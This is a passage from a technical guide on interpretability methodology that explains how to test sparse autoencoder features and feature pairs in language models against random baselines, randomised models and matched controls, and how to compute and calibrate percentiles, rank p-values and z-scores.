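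Korznikov and colleagues tested reconstruction and other common measures more directly, by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. They used three baselines. One fixes the decoder directions, so that only the encoder can learn. Another fixes the encoder's directions, which largely determine the texts on which each feature fires. The remaining one is softer, and lets each decoder direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more. These are the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, averaged over three seeds and with the better kind of random vector for each baseline:

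| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing accuracy measures how well a classifier recognises a concept from a single feature, with 0.5 for guessing. The editing score is measured by swapping features between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo". It averages how often the intended fact (the country) changes and how often other facts (the language) stay the same. Korznikov and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write explanations of features and use them to predict which texts activate each feature. The predictions had an accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft baseline.

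Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. The headline figures come from different baselines, with the frozen decoder doing best at probing and the soft one at editing. In their significance tests, trained SAEs explained more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining probing and editing comparisons are weak evidence of equality because each SAE had only three seeds.

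An edit that changes nothing gets an average editing score of 0.5, because it scores 0 on the intended fact and 1 on the others. One frozen SAE for Llama-3 8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore close to the score for changing nothing, and only the frozen encoder and the soft baseline did substantially better.

The soft baseline is the most serious challenge to trained SAEs, so it matters how random it is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction is below 10^−315. But a decoder direction doesn't have to match a feature exactly to be useful. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random cosines in this space are typically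 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room to learn. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces that 0.6 to 0.31, yet the editing score only fell from 0.728 to 0.681. The soft baseline probably learns something real, but how much it learns has little effect on these scores.

Their experiment with artificial data avoids this ambiguity because the true features are known. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 true features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more frequent than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. If SAEs for language models miss rare features on a similar scale, many dictionary entries may be blends of true features, and a pair may score highly because both entries contain parts of the same true feature.

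Korznikov and colleagues scored single features and whole SAEs rather than pairs, but the baselines would work for pairs too. Researchers could train a frozen SAE on the same text, choose candidates and match controls by the same rules, and count how many candidates score well above their controls. Suppose 8% of candidates from the trained SAE exceed the 95th percentile of their controls, and 7% from the frozen one do. Exceeding that threshold would then be poor evidence that a pair reflects features the SAE learned. The recommendations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also apply to pairs, including using several seeds and reading the gap on each measure separately instead of declaring an overall pass or fail.

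A random dictionary can also serve as a baseline for reproducibility. If two features are real, an SAE trained from another seed should find both again. Researchers usually check this by matching each decoder direction to its closest counterpart in the other SAE, but the closest of many random vectors can be fairly close by chance. With 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match has a cosine of about 0.08. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, as in the artificial data, it is about 0.35. An average cosine of 0.35 would therefore be well above chance for the first SAE but no better than chance for the second.

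*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares the similarity between SAE decoders with the similarity between random dictionaries. In SAEs trained with limited compute, reconstruction seemed to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised the similarity, but agreement on when features fire and what they do improved more slowly. Pairs are harder to reproduce than single features because both features must reappear. If half of an SAE's features reappear in another SAE, independently of each other, only a quarter of its pairs will.

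### Randomised models

Random dictionaries still describe a trained model. To find out how much of a result comes from training, researchers can randomise the model's own weights and train an SAE on its activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made three kinds of randomised model:

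- Random weights throughout, including the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input. The random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings left in place.
- The model as it was before its first training step.

In a further control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

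For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen features, then used each explanation to judge whether the feature fired on marked tokens in a set of texts. In the larger models, explanations scored about as well for randomised models as for trained ones, and only the control with inconsistent token vectors scored near chance. Scores for randomised models were lower in the smallest model. Earlier research on one-layer models also found that such scores could separate trained from random weights.

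Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the feature structure in a random model comes from the text. Suppose the input *x* is a sum of a few active features, so that *x* = *Dz*, where *z* holds the coefficients and most of them are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The feature directions change from *D* to *WD*, but *z* stays the same, so an SAE can find the same sparse features in their new directions. A small experiment suggested that random nonlinear layers can also make activations look sparser, though they leave open which effect matters more in language models.

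Critics of the result reply that most features in randomised models are trivial. In a random model, each token still has a consistent vector, so an SAE can easily learn a feature that fires only on that token. Such features are the easiest to explain, because a description like "fires on the word *file*" predicts their activations almost perfectly. If so, high scores for randomised models would be unsurprising and wouldn't show that a trained model's more abstract features are an illusion.

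Data from Heap and colleagues largely support this reply. For each feature, they measured the entropy of its activation across different tokens, which is low if the feature fires on only a few tokens. Entropy was generally lower in the randomised models. It rose with depth in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but not in the randomised models. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is insufficient evidence that SAEs learn something from training, so their result is compatible with the reply. Both are reasons to compare trained and random models on features with similar entropy instead of on one average.

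For pairs, a randomised model is most useful as a check on co-activation. Two features may fire together because of regularities in the text, and those regularities remain when the weights are random. If an SAE on a randomised model produces as many strongly co-active pairs as an SAE on the trained model, the text or the architecture can explain them.

Interaction scores are harder to compare between a trained model and a randomised one. A random network is still nonlinear, so it will usually produce non-zero interactions, but its logits don't favour correct answers, and an interaction of 0.42 logits may be large in one model and small in another. A relative measure such as the additivity residual would be better. A particular candidate pair also has no counterpart in a randomised model, because that model's SAE learns different features, so the control can test the procedure that found the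 pair but not the pair itself.

### The test in "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability"

In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and recommends a hypothesis test against randomised computation. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to networks with the same architecture but random weights, and reject the null hypothesis only if the trained network's result is clearly stronger.

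The paper demonstrates the problem on the language model BERT with fully random weights. In 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The individual correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. Effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network are harder to deal with, because no correction for the number of tests will remove them. When the paper applied its test to probing, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

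For feature pairs, the test could work like this:

1. Choose one statistic for the whole analysis, such as the share of candidate pairs above the 95th percentile of their matched controls.
2. Calculate it for the trained model.
3. Randomise the model's weights several times. For each version, train a new SAE and repeat every step, including the choice of candidates.
4. Calculate a rank p-value, with the randomised models as the controls.

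Repeating the choice of candidates is important because that choice may itself produce the high scores. The main obstacle is computing time. With 19 randomised models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. Each SAE in the study by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train on one high-end GPU, so training 19 would take about 228 hours, before any pairs were scored. Researchers with fewer randomised models can still report how the trained model compares with each one, without a p-value.

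Full randomisation is also a rather blunt control, since a trained network differs from a random one in almost every way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists narrower alternatives, including randomising a single block of layers, applying a random rotation to a representation, and using a partly trained version of the model. For example, researchers could randomise only the later layers to test whether an interaction depends on them. Unlike full randomisation, this could test a named pair, because it would leave the SAE and the candidate pair intact.

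The paper rightly calls a comparison with random networks a low bar. If a trained network scores higher than random ones, training contributed to the result, but several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained network equally well. This is a particular risk when the model has backup mechanisms, because each may be enough to produce the same behaviour. The comparison also doesn't help if the score measures something other than what is claimed. For example, co-activation doesn't establish a non-additive effect, even if the trained model scores higher than every random one.

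## Turning scores into percentiles, ranks and z-scores

Researchers can use the matched controls to put the invented pair's 0.42 logits on a common scale, but the several ways to build that scale give widely different results.

### Four scales

Let x be the candidate's score, and let m be the number of controls in its stratum. The four usual scales are:

percentile = 100 × (number of controls below x) / m

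rank p-value = (1 + number of controls at or above x) / (1 + m)

z-score = (x − control mean) / control standard deviation

robust z-score = (x − control median) / scaled MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the controls' distances from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the scaled MAD, which equals the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal curve.

In the invented example, the 999 matched controls have a mean score of 0.12, a standard deviation of 0.14, a median of 0.07 and a scaled MAD of 0.08. Of these controls, 61 score 0.42 or more and the other 938 score lower.

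| Scale | Calculation | Result | Assumption | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 100 × 938 / 999 | 93.9 | The controls are a fair sample of the stratum | Describing where the candidate ranks |
| Rank p-value | (1 + 61) / (1 + 999) | 0.062 | Under the null hypothesis, the candidate is equally likely to hold any rank | Testing the null hypothesis |
| z-score | (0.42 − 0.12) / 0.14 | 2.1 | The mean and standard deviation describe the controls well | Comparing candidates that beat every control |
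| Robust z-score | (0.42 − 0.07) / 0.08 | 4.4 | The middle of the distribution sets the right scale | Screening when a few controls are extreme |

### Why the results disagree

On a normal curve, a z-score of 2.1 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.016, and a robust z-score of 4.4 corresponds to about 0.000006. But 6.1% of the controls scored 0.42 or higher.

The disagreement comes from a long upper tail. Half of the controls score within 0.054 of the median, between about 0.02 and 0.12, while a minority score several times higher. If the scores followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, only about 16 of the 999 controls would score 0.42 or above, but 61 do. The robust z-score overstates the candidate's rarity even more, because the tail barely affects the median and the MAD. It correctly shows that the candidate is far from a typical control, but not how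 many controls are just as far away.

Tails like this are probably common for interaction scores. Under the Taylor approximation, a score is roughly the product of two contribution sizes and a curvature, and products of varying quantities tend to have a few very large values.

Ecologists call the ordinary z-score a standardised effect size. R Documentation's *Estimate standardized effect size (SES) and p-value* gives the usual rule that values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test. The invented pair passes with a z-score of 2.1, although its rank p-value is 0.062, above 0.05 even in a one-sided test. R Documentation's *Standard Effect Size* warns that such scores can mislead when the control values are asymmetric. It offers an alternative that converts the rank p-value into the z-score that would have that p-value on a normal curve. Kohl's *p2ses* provides the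 same conversion and credits it to a 2018 article by Botta-Dukát. For the invented pair, the converted score is 1.5. This conversion suits readers who prefer z-scores, but it contains no more information than the p-value and has the same limits, so with 999 controls the score can't exceed 3.1.

The robust z-score is most useful when a few controls have extreme scores. Suppose one of the 999 controls contains something like the crosscoder's feature 562 and scores 10 instead of 0.07. The standard deviation rises from 0.14 to 0.34, and the candidate's z-score falls from 2.1 to 0.8. The rank p-value rises only from 0.062 to 0.063, and the robust z-score stays at about 4.4.

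The robust z-score is undefined if more than half of the controls have the same score, because the MAD it divides by is then zero. In the refusal study by Khan and colleagues, 59 of 75 features had a co-activation of exactly zero, so their robust z-scores would all be undefined.

### Why the rank p-value adds one

Dividing 61 by 999 gives the right estimate of the share of comparable pairs that score at least 0.42, but it doesn't give a valid p-value.

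Under the null hypothesis, the candidate is another pair like the controls, so it is equally likely to hold any of the m + 1 ranks among itself and the m controls. The chance that at most b controls reach its score is therefore (b + 1)/(m + 1). According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), adding the original data to the random draws gives the same result as the formula. In the example, 62 of the 1,000 pairs, including the candidate, score at least 0.42.

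Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate what happens without the correction. If researchers reject the null hypothesis whenever b/m is at most α, the real false-positive rate is

(⌊mα⌋ + 1) / (m + 1)

where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. With 20 controls and α = 0.05, the rate is 2/21 = 0.095, almost twice what the test claims. With α = 0.01 it is 1/21 = 0.048, nearly five times too high. With 999 controls and α = 0.05, the rate is exactly 0.05, so for a single test the correction hardly matters.

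It matters much more in a large search. Phipson and Smyth consider testing 30,000 genes, with 1,000 random permutations per gene. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a more extreme score than any of their permutations and receive a p-value of zero, which stays significant under any correction for the number of tests. A search through the 134 million pairs of a 16,384-feature dictionary, with 999 controls for each pair, would produce about 134,000 such zeros.

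The correction is right to include the candidate's score in the list for a test, because a p-value is by definition a probability under the null hypothesis. *Biased, as it should be* (2013) attributes an objection to Pesarin and Salmaso, who point out that the candidate's score comes from the same distribution as the random ones only if the null hypothesis is true, so it doesn't belong in the list if the hypothesis is false. This is a fair point about estimation. Researchers can avoid the dispute by reporting both the percentile, which leaves the candidate out, and the p-value, which includes it.

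The formula is exact when the control pairs are all different and exclude the candidate. If the draws can repeat, the exact p-value is slightly lower. Phipson and Smyth give an example with 252 possible arrangements and 100 random draws, none of which reaches the observed value. The formula gives a p-value of 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080. The formula is therefore too strict when draws can repeat, but it doesn't produce extra false positives.

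Phipson and Smyth also warn that permutation assumes independent items, and that genes usually aren't independent. Control pairs that share features aren't independent either, and adding one to the counts doesn't fix that.

### Ties

Continuous scores like logits rarely tie, but counts and sparse averages often do. Suppose a candidate's features fire together on 3 tokens, and of 999 controls, 10 have more than 3 such tokens and 40 have exactly 3. Counting the ties against the candidate gives (1 + 50)/1,000 = 0.051, while counting only the 10 higher controls gives (1 + 10)/1,000 = 0.011.

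The rank p-value should count controls that tie with the candidate. Otherwise, when most pairs score zero, a candidate that also scores zero could look unusual. If 800 of 999 controls score zero and the other 199 score higher, a candidate at zero should have a p-value of 1, but ignoring ties would give 0.2.

Researchers have more choice in how they count ties for percentiles. The definition above counts only controls strictly below the candidate, so the pair at zero is at percentile 0. Counting half of the ties as below would put it at percentile 40, which better describes its place in the middle of a large tied group. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which tests features learned from DNA sequences, similarly gives tied values their average rank. Either convention is acceptable if researchers name it and apply it to every pair.

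### Signed scores and two-sided tests

The four-run interaction can be positive or negative, so the test depends on the direction claimed. If the researchers predicted a positive interaction before scoring the pair, they need a one-sided test that counts the controls scoring at or above the candidate. If they predicted a negative one, they should count the controls scoring at or below it, and a percentile near 0 is as notable as one near 100 is for a positive prediction.

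Researchers who would have accepted a score of either sign need a two-sided test. One method doubles the smaller of the two one-sided p-values and caps the result at 1. This would raise the invented pair's p-value from 0.062 to 0.124. Another method replaces every score with its absolute value and then counts as before.

Doubling the smaller one-sided p-value and comparing absolute values can give very different results when the controls aren't centred on zero. Suppose most controls have small positive scores and a candidate scores −0.20. Of 999 controls, 4 score −0.20 or lower and 180 score 0.20 or higher. Doubling gives p = 2 × (4 + 1)/1,000 = 0.010, while comparing absolute values gives p = (4 + 180 + 1)/1,000 = 0.185.

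Both results are valid. The first shows that a score this negative is rare, and the second shows that interactions of this size are common. Doubling is better for a claim that an interaction is unusual in either direction, while absolute values suit a claim about strength alone. Halving a two-sided p-value gives the correct one-sided value only when the control distribution is symmetric.

Researchers should also decide whether to take absolute values before or after averaging over prompts. If a pair scores +0.3 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the rest, its average is 0, but its average absolute score is 0.3. Averaging absolute scores captures interactions that change sign, but it also turns random noise into a positive score, so the controls need the same treatment.

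### Pairs that beat every control

The number of controls sets a floor on the rank p-value:

| Controls | Smallest possible one-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1/21 = 0.048 |
| 200 | 1/201 = 0.005 |
| 999 | 1/1,000 = 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 1/100,001 ≈ 0.00001 |

Twenty controls are therefore just enough for a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, but too few for a two-sided test that doubles the p-value, because the smallest possible p-value is then 0.095.

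Some tests use so few controls that only the smallest possible p-value falls below 0.05. In their WordNet experiment, He and colleagues compared each category's probe with 20 control probes of each kind, so a p-value below 0.05 requires scoring above all 20 (1/21 = 0.048). They note that their threshold, the 95th percentile, is slightly less strict because it lies between the two largest control values. A category could exceed it while scoring below one control, which gives a p-value of 2/21 = 0.095.

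Using few controls doesn't make the test invalid. Phipson and Smyth emphasise that, with the correct formula, it only lowers the chance of detecting a real effect. But the result also varies more from one draw of controls to another. If 6.1% of comparable pairs score at least 0.42, the chance that 20 random ones all score less is 0.939²⁰ = 0.28. In more than a quarter of draws, then, the invented pair would outscore every control and have a p-value of 0.048. With 999 independent controls, the 95% interval for the share of comparable pairs that score this high is about 4.8% to 7.8%.

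Percentiles and rank p-values also can't distinguish between candidates that beat every control. Suppose none of the 999 matched controls scores above 0.80, and two new candidates from the same stratum score 0.90 and 3.00. Both have a percentile of 100 and a p-value of 0.001. Their z-scores, 5.6 and 20.6, show how far each lies beyond the controls.

Within one stratum, the raw scores already show this. A z-score is more useful when the candidates come from different strata, because it adjusts for each stratum's centre and spread. He et al. used z-scores this way to find the period of training in which the unembedding matrix changed most. For each window of training steps, they compared a score with 200 versions computed after shifting the underlying measurements in time. They chose the window with the highest z-score and reported a rank p-value for it. The p-value was 0.005 in both Pythia-160M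 and Pythia-1B, the lowest possible with 200 shifted versions, so if several windows had scored above all their shifted versions, they would have tied on p-value.

Ranking by z-score assumes that the control distributions have similar shapes. Otherwise, a score 5 standard deviations above the mean may be exceptional in one stratum and fairly ordinary in another. Turning a z-score into a p-value requires a much stronger assumption. Under a normal curve, a z-score of 5.6 has a p-value of about 1 in 80 million, which 999 controls cannot confirm. Without any assumption about shape, the share of scores at least z standard deviations above the mean can be as high as 1/(1 + z²), or 3% when z is 5.6. The controls give a tighter estimate than this limit, but they only support a p-value of around one in a thousand or less, and researchers need more controls to support a smaller one.

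### When the denominator misleads

The permutation test in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* illustrates a different problem with z-scores. The researchers looked for features that separate Qwen3-1.7B's answers to introspective questions from its answers to practical requests, such as recipes. They compared 1,633 introspective answers that contained words like "consciousness" with 1,994 practical ones, subtracting each feature's mean activation on the practical answers from its mean on the introspective ones. The largest difference among the SAE's roughly 32,000 features was 31.55.

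They then shuffled the labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These maxima had a mean of 1.43 (95% interval 0.60 to 3.34), and none reached the observed maximum of 31.55. The p-value is therefore 1/201, just under 0.005. Comparing the observed maximum with other maxima was important because the largest of 32,000 differences will be fairly high even with random labels.

The researchers used the raw difference here because a z-scored version made random labels look stronger than the real ones. Their z-score divided by the standard deviation across all features under the same labels. With random labels, this standard deviation consists mostly of reconstruction noise and is very small. These invented values show how that can reverse the result:

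| | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 30 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation across features | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Largest z-score | 30 | 50 |

The largest raw difference is 20 times higher with the real labels, but the largest z-score is higher with the random ones.

The control-based z-score defined above doesn't have this problem because its mean and standard deviation come from the controls (here, the 200 maxima), so the denominator is the same for every labelling. The same problem does arise for feature pairs if researchers divide each pair's average interaction by its own standard deviation across prompts. A control pair with a tiny but steady interaction, averaging 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, would score 10, while a candidate averaging 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.20 would score only 2.1.

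Dividing by a standard error creates another problem, because the standard error shrinks as the amount of text grows. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses such a score in its ablation test, which subtracts the harm elsewhere from the harm to a feature's own token and divides the difference by its standard error. A feature passes if the score exceeds 1.96 and the ablation also raises the loss on the feature's own token. With four times as much text, the same difference would score about twice as high, so even a negligible effect can eventually pass 1.96. In a separate experiment on missing quantities in physical systems, a rule based only on significance gave false alarms when there were small calibration errors but nothing was missing. Requiring the discrepancy to exceed the scale of the noise removed these false alarms.

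### Comparing strata and reporting the raw difference

If the null hypothesis is true and the matching works, a candidate from any stratum is equally likely to land at any percentile of its own controls. Percentiles from different strata are therefore comparable as ranks. Among 100 candidates for which the null hypothesis is true, about 5 should exceed the 95th percentile of their own controls, even if their contributions differ in size.

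They are not comparable as effect sizes, as two invented candidates show:

| | Stratum with large contributions | Stratum with small contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's score (logits) | 0.80 | 0.020 |
| Control median (logits) | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| Percentile | 99 | 99 |
| Candidate minus control median (logits) | 0.73 | 0.018 |

The two candidates are equally unusual for their stratum, but the first exceeds its typical control by about 40 times as much. Differences between percentiles are also hard to interpret within a single stratum. In the main example, the 44 points between the median and the candidate cover 0.35 logits, while the 6 points above it could cover several logits if the highest controls are extreme.

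A z-score doesn't solve this problem, since it can be large because the controls vary little. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, by Fiel Peres, gives a medical example in which two groups differ by 0.2 mmol/L in blood glucose, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standardised difference of 0.8 looks large, but the change would often make no clinical difference.

Researchers should therefore report the raw difference beside any normalised score. *A disease-contextualized atlas of proteome-scale molecular influences of natural products* (2026) comes close to this for a group of 34 compounds. It compares the group's median score with the medians of 10,000 matched groups, and reports the observed median, the mean of the matched medians and their spread separately. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) uses both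 kinds of number for SAE features in a protein model. It uses a z-score to identify features that are significantly more common in one set of sequences, then ranks those features by a log odds ratio, which measures how much more common they are.

When control scores have a long tail, a pair's difference from their median is usually easier to interpret than its difference from their mean. For the invented pair, the researchers would report a score of 0.42 logits against a control median of 0.07, a difference of 0.35, along with the percentile of 93.9 and the rank p-value of 0.062. If the other tokens' logits stay the same, adding 0.35 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e^0.35, or about 1.4, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 13.6%.

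## Checking the control distribution before trusting a result

The invented pair's p-value of 0.062 depends on the assumption that a pair with no special link between its features is equally likely to hold any rank among its matched controls. Researchers can test part of this assumption by running the whole procedure on pairs that nobody has proposed as related and counting the false alarms.

### Held-out controls

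The steps are:

1. Draw more controls than the comparison needs, and set some of them aside before looking at any scores. The rest are the reference controls.
2. Treat each held-out pair as if it were the candidate. Choose its prompts by the same rule, find its stratum and score it with the same code.
3. Calculate its rank p-value against the reference controls.
4. Check whether the p-values are close to uniform, so that about 5% of them are 0.05 or less, about 50% are 0.50 or less, and so on.

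The held-out pairs have to be separate from the reference controls. Gao and Zhao (2023), in *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics*, ranked proteins from mouse brain cells against other proteins that the treatment should not affect. They point out that ranking the control proteins among themselves always gives p-values evenly spaced between 0 and 1. A histogram of those p-values will therefore look flat whatever the scores are.

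A random split has a milder version of the same problem. If researchers score 1,999 controls together and then divide the scores at random, the two halves are interchangeable, so the p-values will be nearly uniform even if the controls match the candidate very poorly. The held-out pairs should therefore resemble the candidate as closely as the pool allows, not just the average reference control. Ideally, they also contain different features from the reference controls. Otherwise, a feature that scores high with every partner would raise the scores in both sets, and the check would miss it.

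In the invented example, the researchers have 999 reference controls and score 1,000 held-out controls against them. A held-out pair gets a p-value of 0.05 or less if at most 49 reference controls score as high as it does, and about 50 held-out pairs should manage this. If the threshold were exact, the count would have a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9,

and would fall between about 36 and 64 in 95% of cases. But the threshold comes from a sample of 999 controls, which adds about as much uncertainty again. The standard deviation rises to 9.7, and the range widens to about 31 to 69.

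The share of low p-values can be acceptable overall but wrong within strata. If half the held-out pairs have large contributions and half have small ones, and 10% of the first group but none of the second have p-values of 0.05 or less, the overall share is exactly 5%. Efron (2008) makes a similar point in *Rejoinder*, a reply to commentators on his work on large-scale testing, where he says the tests that belong together are not always "All the ones the investigator put on my desk."

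Checks within strata are much less precise, though. If a stratum has 199 reference controls and 200 held-out controls, about 10 of the held-out controls should have p-values of 0.05 or less, but any count from about 3 to 20 is compatible with good calibration. Researchers with many small strata will detect only large calibration failures in any one of them.

### Reading a quantile plot

A quantile plot checks the whole distribution, whereas counting the p-values below 0.05 checks it at only one point. Researchers sort the held-out p-values and plot each one against the value expected at its position, which is about k/(n + 1) for the k-th smallest of n. They usually plot the negative base-10 logarithm on both axes, so that 0.01 becomes 2 and 0.001 becomes 3, which spreads out the small p-values that matter most.

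Calibrated p-values lie close to the diagonal. With inflation, the p-values are too small, so the points rise above the diagonal and the test produces too many false alarms. With deflation, the p-values are too large, so the points fall below the diagonal and the test misses effects it should detect. With heavy tails, the points follow the diagonal for most of its length, then climb steeply at the end.

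The table illustrates each pattern with invented numbers. The two-sided p-values are calculated from z-scores as if control scores followed a standard normal distribution. The actual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 in the inflated column and 0.75 in the deflated one. In the last column, 98% of pairs fit the assumption and the other 2% have a standard deviation of 3.

| Share of held-out controls | Calibrated: their p-values are at most | Inflated | Deflated | Heavy tail |
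|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.22 | 0.090 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.053 | 0.0035 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.00008 | 0.014 | 0.000000004 |

Such errors occur in real data. In *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008), the standard normal curve is too narrow for one gene-expression data set and too wide for another. For the second, *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) estimates a standard deviation of 0.75.

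Rank p-values don't require normally distributed scores, so a long tail is harmless if the reference and held-out controls share it. With 999 reference controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and only about one in 1,000 held-out pairs should have it. If the held-out scores had a heavier tail than the reference scores, more pairs would have that value. Fifteen pairs at 0.001 would suggest that the held-out set contains a kind of pair that the reference set lacks.

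An ordinary histogram is also useful because a logarithmic plot compresses the larger p-values into a corner. When Gao and Zhao tried a t-test on the protein data, the p-values bunched around 0.5, which suggests that the test had overestimated the spread of the scores, a form of deflation. When they instead calculated p-values from ranks among the control proteins, those of the 740 proteins under study were nearly uniform apart from a spike near zero, as expected if most of the proteins are unaffected and a minority respond.

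### The invented example fails the check

Of the 1,000 held-out controls, 118 have p-values of 0.05 or less. This is about ten standard deviations above the expected 50, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The test's nominal false-positive rate is 5%, but its actual rate for pairs like the candidate is about 12%.

The candidate's p-value was 0.062, but at least 118 held-out controls had lower p-values. A fairer p-value for the candidate is therefore at least 119/1,001, or about 0.12, which makes the evidence for this pair even weaker.

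Several mistakes could produce such a count:

| Likely cause | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reference controls have smaller contributions than the candidate | Held-out percentiles rise with contribution size | Tighten the caliper or narrow the strata |
| The prompts suit the held-out pairs better than the reference controls | The excess shrinks when every pair has its own prompts | Choose prompts for all pairs by one rule |
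| Someone removed high-scoring reference controls, or the code recorded failed runs as zero | The reference set has missing pairs or too many zeros | Restore the pairs and rerun the failures |
| A few features supply most of the reference scores | The count changes greatly with a new draw | Cap how often a feature can appear |
| The p-values come from z-scores, but the scores have a long tail | The plot leaves the diagonal only at the end | Use rank p-values |

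The last cause can't apply here because the researchers used ranks. Shared features are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the 999 reference pairs overlapped so much that they gave only as much information as 100 independent pairs, the count could reach about 100 by chance, but 118 would still be surprising.

A difference in size is a more plausible explanation. The candidate's contributions are large for its pool, so most pairs inside any caliper will have smaller contributions than the candidate. The researchers chose the held-out pairs to be as close to the candidate as possible, so those pairs would have larger contributions than the reference controls. If control scores are roughly lognormal, with a median of 0.07 and 6.1% of them at 0.42 or more, contributions only 30% larger would be enough to raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 11.8%.

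After a repair, the researchers need new held-out controls, because adjusting the caliper until the same 1,000 pairs give an acceptable count fits the procedure to those pairs. They should also avoid looking at the candidate's new p-value while choosing between repairs, since they could be tempted to stop at one that favours the candidate.

### Trends that remain after matching

Covariate balance shows whether candidates and controls have similar properties, but not whether the remaining differences affect the score. To check this, researchers can plot each held-out pair's percentile against each matching property. If the matching is good, there should be no trend. With 1,000 independent held-out pairs, correlations due to chance have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a correlation of 0.2 would clearly indicate a problem with the matching.

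Suppose the fifth of held-out pairs with the smallest contributions have an average percentile of 38, and the fifth with the largest have an average of 62. The average over all pairs could still be 50, but a candidate with large contributions would get a percentile that is too high, and one with small contributions would get a percentile that is too low. Researchers can also make the same plot for properties they did not match on, because a trend there shows that they should have matched on that property too.

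Matching an average can leave the rest of a distribution badly mismatched. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that shows this. The paper's method finds equivalent items in different formal systems, such as the same theorem written for two proof assistants. It represents each item by its SAE features, gives rare features more weight, and looks for the most similar item in the other system.

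To test whether the learned features mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one that also had 131,072 features. They set its activation threshold so that the average number of active features per token was close to the SAE's (122.6 against 127.8). But the median for the random encoder was only 50, and 11% of its features never fired on the sample used to set the threshold. They attribute this to using one threshold for every random feature. The model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the SAE has a separate threshold for each feature.

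The SAE did significantly better than the random dictionary in 16 of 17 comparisons, and Yang and colleagues had written down beforehand which results would make them withdraw their claim. For matching theorems between the proof assistants Lean 4 and HOL Light, the SAE scored 0.898 and the random dictionary 0.349, on a scale where 1 means that the right item always ranks first. A better-matched control probably wouldn't eliminate a gap this large, but the random dictionary was a weaker control than "same width and sparsity" implies, particularly for a method that depends on how rarely features fire.

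The mismatch would matter even more for pairs. A token with n active features has n(n − 1)/2 co-active pairs, so tokens with many active features contribute a disproportionate share of the pairs. For example, if every token in one dictionary has about 122.5 active features, while in another half the tokens have 50 and half have 195, the averages are equal but the second dictionary has about 35% more co-active pairs per token. Researchers who build a random dictionary for pair tests should therefore give each random feature its own threshold, so that it fires as often as a particular SAE feature. They should then also compare the distribution of active features per token between the two dictionaries.

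### Repeated draws and new prompts

A sound comparison shouldn't depend on which controls researchers happen to draw. With 999 independent controls, the invented pair's p-value should usually stay between about 0.05 and 0.08. Researchers can check this by redrawing the full set of controls 20 times. A wider spread suggests that a few features dominate some of the draws.

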